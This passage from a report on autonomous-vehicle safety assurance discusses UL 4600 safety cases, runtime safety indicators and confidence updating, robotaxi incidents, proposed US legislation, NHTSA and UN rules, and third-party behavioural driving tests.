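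| A new violation of an SPI before the analysis of the previous one is complete | The safety team is falling behind, and the fleet needs immediate contingency measures |
| Repeated violations of the same SPI after a response | The response was ineffective |
| Further violations after the developer has restricted operation | The fleet needs tighter restrictions or grounding |

The first of these is a lagging indicator, since it reveals a gap in coverage only after a loss. The second is more useful because a high-level claim can fail without anyone being hurt. For example, a vehicle may pass too close to a pedestrian even though every indicator for its sensors and brakes looks normal. The third needs little more than the dates when violations arrive and analyses finish, and it can show a growing company that its safety team is too small.

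All of this is conceptual analysis. Ratiu and colleagues did not test their argument or the meta-SPIs on a fleet. They describe the set as an incomplete starting point and leave validation to future work.

### Updating confidence from operating data

An SPI is either violated or not, so it gives little information about how much confidence a claim still deserves. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, makes the same criticism of runtime monitoring in general. It adds that a vehicle may be unable to determine with certainty which conditions it is in, such as whether it is raining, so the evidence for each condition is uncertain too.

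Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace the yes-or-no result with three numbers for each claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the numbers are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

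They tried the method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. They then added some uncertainty by hand because the test data might be poor.

In operation, the SPI covers ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give the SPI a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

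Simply adding these observations to the test results would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames carry little weight against 2,440 cones. Herd and colleagues therefore combine the old and new evidence and then apply an immediate penalty, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. They acknowledge that this departs from standard Bayesian updating. The penalty makes the resulting number a better warning of violations, but the number is no longer the ordinary probability that the claim is true.

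In the simulated drives, belief dropped when the software missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and then recovered slowly. It rose gradually in a stretch without violations. After a short night drive, much uncertainty remained because the software had gathered little evidence.

A real vehicle would be harder to monitor because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but one badly placed row of cones can spoil the results for several groups. The threshold is lenient for a detector that found 96 per cent of cones in testing. A version that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would cause no violations, and confidence in it would rise. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on well-chosen thresholds.

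Conditions can also change after the developer has gathered the evidence. Developers often either reuse all the evidence from their earlier failure-free operation or discard it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for an approach between these two. Their example is a vehicle that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving but 9 per cent of summer driving, so an assessor might be 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

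Bayesian inference normally starts from a precise prior belief, which is hard to justify. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ask for only a few constraints, including the 90 per cent confidence about summer and 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They consider every prior belief consistent with these constraints and report the lowest confidence that any such belief gives.

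The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer ones would, and each further winter scenario adds less.

Most of that confidence comes from the initial 80 per cent, which the developer must justify by other means. The calculation also covers only failure-free operation of an unchanged vehicle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates, a more frequent change for many fleets, to future work.

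## 2020 to 2026: assessment, later editions, use and law

Operating data can contradict a safety case, but someone must first judge whether the argument is good enough to put vehicles on the road. UL 4600 requires two checks. Members of the development team carry out a technical review, which the first edition called a self-audit. An independent assessor then carries out what Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes as primarily an audit of completeness and traceability.

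For the claim that a robotaxi detects pedestrians well enough, the team would ask whether missing them in 0.2 per cent of frames is acceptable, and whether the recordings resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. The assessor would mainly check that the safety case responds to every prompt that applies, that evidence supports each claim, and that a reader can trace the 0.2 per cent figure to the tests that produced it. A safety case could pass this audit even if the engineers had badly underestimated how often people step into the road, a mistake that they are best placed to notice themselves.

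### Employed assessors and private results

In a 2019 paper on the planned standard, Koopman and his co-authors called for external assessment. The published standard requires only that the assessor be independent of the development team, so a company can appoint one of its own employees. Mobility Engineering Tech reported that Koopman still encouraged developers to hire an outside firm such as Intertek or Lloyd's Register.

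The company can also keep the result private. Koopman said that once the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessor's report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard but does not reproduce the case's contents.

Confidentiality is the main argument for these rules. A detailed safety case describes the weak points of a vehicle's sensors and software, which would interest competitors and anyone planning to interfere with the vehicle. Engineers who expected the public to read it might also write less frankly about those weak points. The rules also limit costs, since a developer has to buy a copy of the standard but owes UL no fee for conforming to it, and a small company can use an assessor from another department.

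The disadvantage is that the public cannot tell whether a company passed, failed or never tried. An assessor employed by the company also depends on it for a salary and may find it hard to delay a launch. Although confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the safety case, it is a weak one for withholding the result, because a developer could publish the assessor's name and employer, the edition used, the software version and the outcome without revealing anything about its sensors.

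The assessment market can be confusing because two related organizations share the UL name. The non-profit now called UL Standards & Engagement publishes the standard but does not sell assessments. UL Solutions, a separate for-profit company, sells them, and in 2021 it was a member of the panel that votes on the standard. In its article on the third edition, UL Solutions calls a trusted, independent third party "a crucial element for safety". The standard doesn't require a third party, and UL Solutions earns money by acting as one.

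### The second and third editions

The second edition, dated 15 March 2022, revised the clauses on the safety case, hazards and risks, assessment, sensors and object tracking, according to UL's list of changes. It also added a requirement that an occupant or authorised operator can always get out of the vehicle safely on demand. It renamed "self-audit" to "self-assessment", which better describes a review of technical substance. UL Standards & Engagement also lists revisions on hazard logs and the difference between external and independent assessment.

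UL had meanwhile begun a separate standard for autonomous trucks, UL 4600-2. Its panel concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify a second standard, and UL merged the two panels. The third edition of UL 4600, published on 17 March 2023, included examples specific to trucking, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains.

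The third edition also covers platoons, in which vehicles travel as a team. A developer can write the safety case for one vehicle or for the whole platoon, but designing for the platoon must not make any single vehicle less safe. For example, a developer could not justify a higher risk for the last truck on the grounds that closer spacing might save the platoon fuel.

Two new clauses, 10.6.6 and 10.6.7, concern what a vehicle does after an incident. They appeared about six months before a crash in San Francisco in which a robotaxi hit someone and then caused serious further harm.

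There is no sign of a fourth edition. UL's catalogue still listed the third edition as the most recent in June 2026, although Koopman had expected updates every year or two. Nearly 40 voting members continue to work on the standard. The long gap gives developers a stable text, but it also means the standard does not yet reflect most of the industry's experience with driverless fleets.

### Adoption and conformance

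Uber's self-driving unit published its Safety Case Framework on 16 July 2019, more than eight months before the first edition of UL 4600, and allowed others to reuse it under a Creative Commons licence. The framework therefore contributed to the standard rather than resulting from it. Beuse, the unit's head of safety, said Uber had much to contribute because it had already been working on the problem for some time. He added, "Anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do."

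Gatik, whose autonomous trucks deliver goods for companies such as Walmart and Kroger, calls UL 4600 the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework in a statement quoted by UL Standards & Engagement. It also credits the standard with "dictating a level of safety", although under UL 4600 the developer chooses that level.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, described UL 4600 in its 2020 paper on safety methodologies without committing to conform to it. Its published approach aims to establish the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of hazards in that approach: those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service.

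None of these statements is a claim of assessed conformance. A company can use the idea of a safety case, or work through the prompts, without completing both checks. Companies that do complete them may not disclose it, so nobody outside the industry can count the conforming vehicles.

Nobody appears to have published a study that links conformance with UL 4600 to fewer crashes. Researchers would need to know which developers conform, and then compare their vehicles with others on similar roads. With only a handful of developers, they would also find it hard to separate the effect of the standard from that of better sensors or more cautious driving.

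Good crash records, such as the one in a US insurance institute's 2026 study of Waymo, can be evidence that robotaxis crash less than human drivers, but they do not show why. They also cover only the harms that are counted. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its vehicles had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A company can have few injuries per kilometre and still have a dangerous fault in situations its vehicles rarely encounter.

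### Robotaxi incidents and the definition of safety

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging them about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move again until it has established where that person is.

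UL 4600's definition of a loss already includes such an injury, so the definition was not the main problem there. Obstructing emergency crews fits the existing definitions less well. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may have neither malfunctioned nor crashed, and the two ISO standards mainly cover malfunctions and crashes.

Koopman and Widen credit UL 4600 with better mechanisms for finding hazards after deployment, but its measure of safety is still the item's total risk. Suppose a fleet blocks fire engines 100 times, for two minutes each time, and nobody is hurt. Each event has low severity, so together they may add little to the total, even if most of them delay crews serving the same neighbourhood. Eleven of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls.

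Koopman and Widen trace the gaps to four jobs that used to belong to the driver:

- coping with things that nobody foresaw, such as a road of wet concrete in which one robotaxi got stuck
- recognising when conditions exceed the vehicle's limits
- fitting in with other people and services, even when a mobile network overloaded by a concert strands several vehicles at once
- obeying legal and ethical limits that a calculation of total risk might override

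To close these gaps, they propose that the safety case show that the system meets a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or other aspects of the system. One constraint would usually limit total risk. Another might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates. A third might keep vehicles off a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

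Constraints also rule out some trade-offs that would be acceptable if only total harm counted. One manufacturer programmed its driving software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study found that this prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce total harm, a constraint requiring vehicles to obey traffic law would forbid it.

The new definition of a loss would include harm to society beyond the crash, such as blocked emergency routes. The definition of a safety case would no longer refer to "a given environment", since the vehicle must also respond acceptably when it leaves that environment. The argument would have to be "sound" instead of "valid". In logic, a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true.

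This would reduce the developer's freedom to choose a convenient target, but only if somebody else sets at least some of the constraints. A developer who decides which stakeholders to consult can still leave out an inconvenient one. Constraints can also conflict, as when the only way to clear a lane for a fire engine is to enter a crowded crossing, and the definitions do not specify which should take priority. Koopman and Widen present the definitions as the start of a discussion. The third edition of UL 4600 predates the proposal, so it keeps the older definitions.

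### Safety cases in proposed US law

No federal law in force in December 2026 requires a safety case for an automated vehicle, but two bills in Congress would. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, covers commercial vehicles with Level 3 automation or above. These are mainly vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, so the bill does not cover most robotaxis.

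The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard, and manufacturers would certify their own compliance. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the safety case would have to support the conclusion that the vehicle provides "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one. It would also have to describe the hardware and software, the ODD, the engineering methods and a cybersecurity plan. Sidley notes that regulators may struggle to evaluate whether a manufacturer's case is adequate.

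Sidley's summary does not mention UL 4600. UL Standards & Engagement promotes the standard as a way to produce the kind of safety case the bill requires, but does not claim that the bill names UL 4600.

A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, the full House has never voted on the bill. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) wrote on 6 November that a vote was unlikely before the new Congress in January. Congress has instead extended the existing highway law until 11 December, according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026). Rick Larsen, who is due to chair the committee from January, wants to use the bill as the starting point for a new one.

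The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would also cover robotaxis and private cars. It would prohibit the sale of an automated driving system or vehicle without a safety case, which the manufacturer would have to give NHTSA on request. It sets a deadline of 30 September 2027 for the final rule. Its safety case provisions use the automation levels from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE, but do not mention UL 4600. The bill is still pending, and by June the parties on its committee had not reached agreement.

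| | UL 4600 | BUILD America 250 Act | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of safety | Chosen by the developer | At least that of a human-driven commercial vehicle | No unreasonable risk |
| Who checks the safety case | The team and an independent assessor | The manufacturer certifies compliance | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to request the case |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary standard | Approved in committee only | Pending in committee |

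The comparison with human drivers would give trucks a common target, which UL 4600 lacks, but manufacturers could still dispute which drivers and roads to compare. The SELF DRIVE Act sets a less definite target because manufacturers must include their own acceptance criteria in the safety case. Both bills would have legal force, but they rely on self-certification, which provides less independent scrutiny than the assessor UL 4600 requires.

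### NHTSA and the United Nations

NHTSA (2024) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme closer to UL 4600. Applicants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and conformance to industry standards. The agency withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA cited its re-evaluation of the proposal, the comments it had received and progress on other initiatives.

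NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, its top official, wants objective requirements that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's account of the plan does not mention UL 4600, which NHTSA discussed by name in its 2020 framework. In July 2026, Morrison also told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation as saying that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with these crews "is a danger to the general public".

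The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) lists rigorous testing, audited safety governance, continuous monitoring and data recording among the manufacturers' duties. The list does not include UL 4600. Audited governance goes further than UL 4600 in one respect, because a company that must pass an audit to sell its vehicles cannot simply keep a bad result private.

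### Testing the vehicle instead of the argument

Liu and colleagues propose that third parties test how the vehicle drives, without knowing its internal design. Their Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. Testers put the vehicle through set situations, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of risk, and record whether it crashes in each trial.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often an autonomous vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic by running it in a simulation built from recordings of real driving. Because crashes are rare, the simulation makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for this, a technique called importance sampling.

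Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and the vehicle crashes in one of every 50 such encounters. The true rate is one crash per 50,000 trips, so a plain simulation would need about that many trips to produce one. If the test inserts a dangerous cut-in on every second trip, a crash occurs about once in 100 trips. Cut-ins are now 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash is counted as 1/500 of a crash, and the estimate is again one per 50,000 trips.

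The estimated crash rate depends on the model of traffic. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on one trip in 100, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Hazards missing from the simulated traffic do not affect the estimate. A test scored only on whether a crash occurs would also miss what a vehicle does afterwards, such as dragging a pedestrian.

Liu and colleagues criticise UL 4600 and the ISO standards as "vehicle-centric" because they assess the vehicle's systems but neglect its effect on surrounding traffic. That criticism fits ISO 26262 better than UL 4600, whose safety case must cover infrastructure, interactions with people and many kinds of loss. Their point about priorities is stronger. They cite research in which more than 90 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer could spend months on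 lightning and tyre treads while the vehicle still made poor decisions in ordinary traffic.

An outside test also gives the public a result that does not depend on the developer's reasoning, but it can't show whether the depot will replace worn brakes, and a software update may make the result out of date. Developers can use such tests as evidence within a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act would connect the two approaches by requiring the safety case to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including recognising the limits of its ODD and responding to school buses and emergency vehicles.
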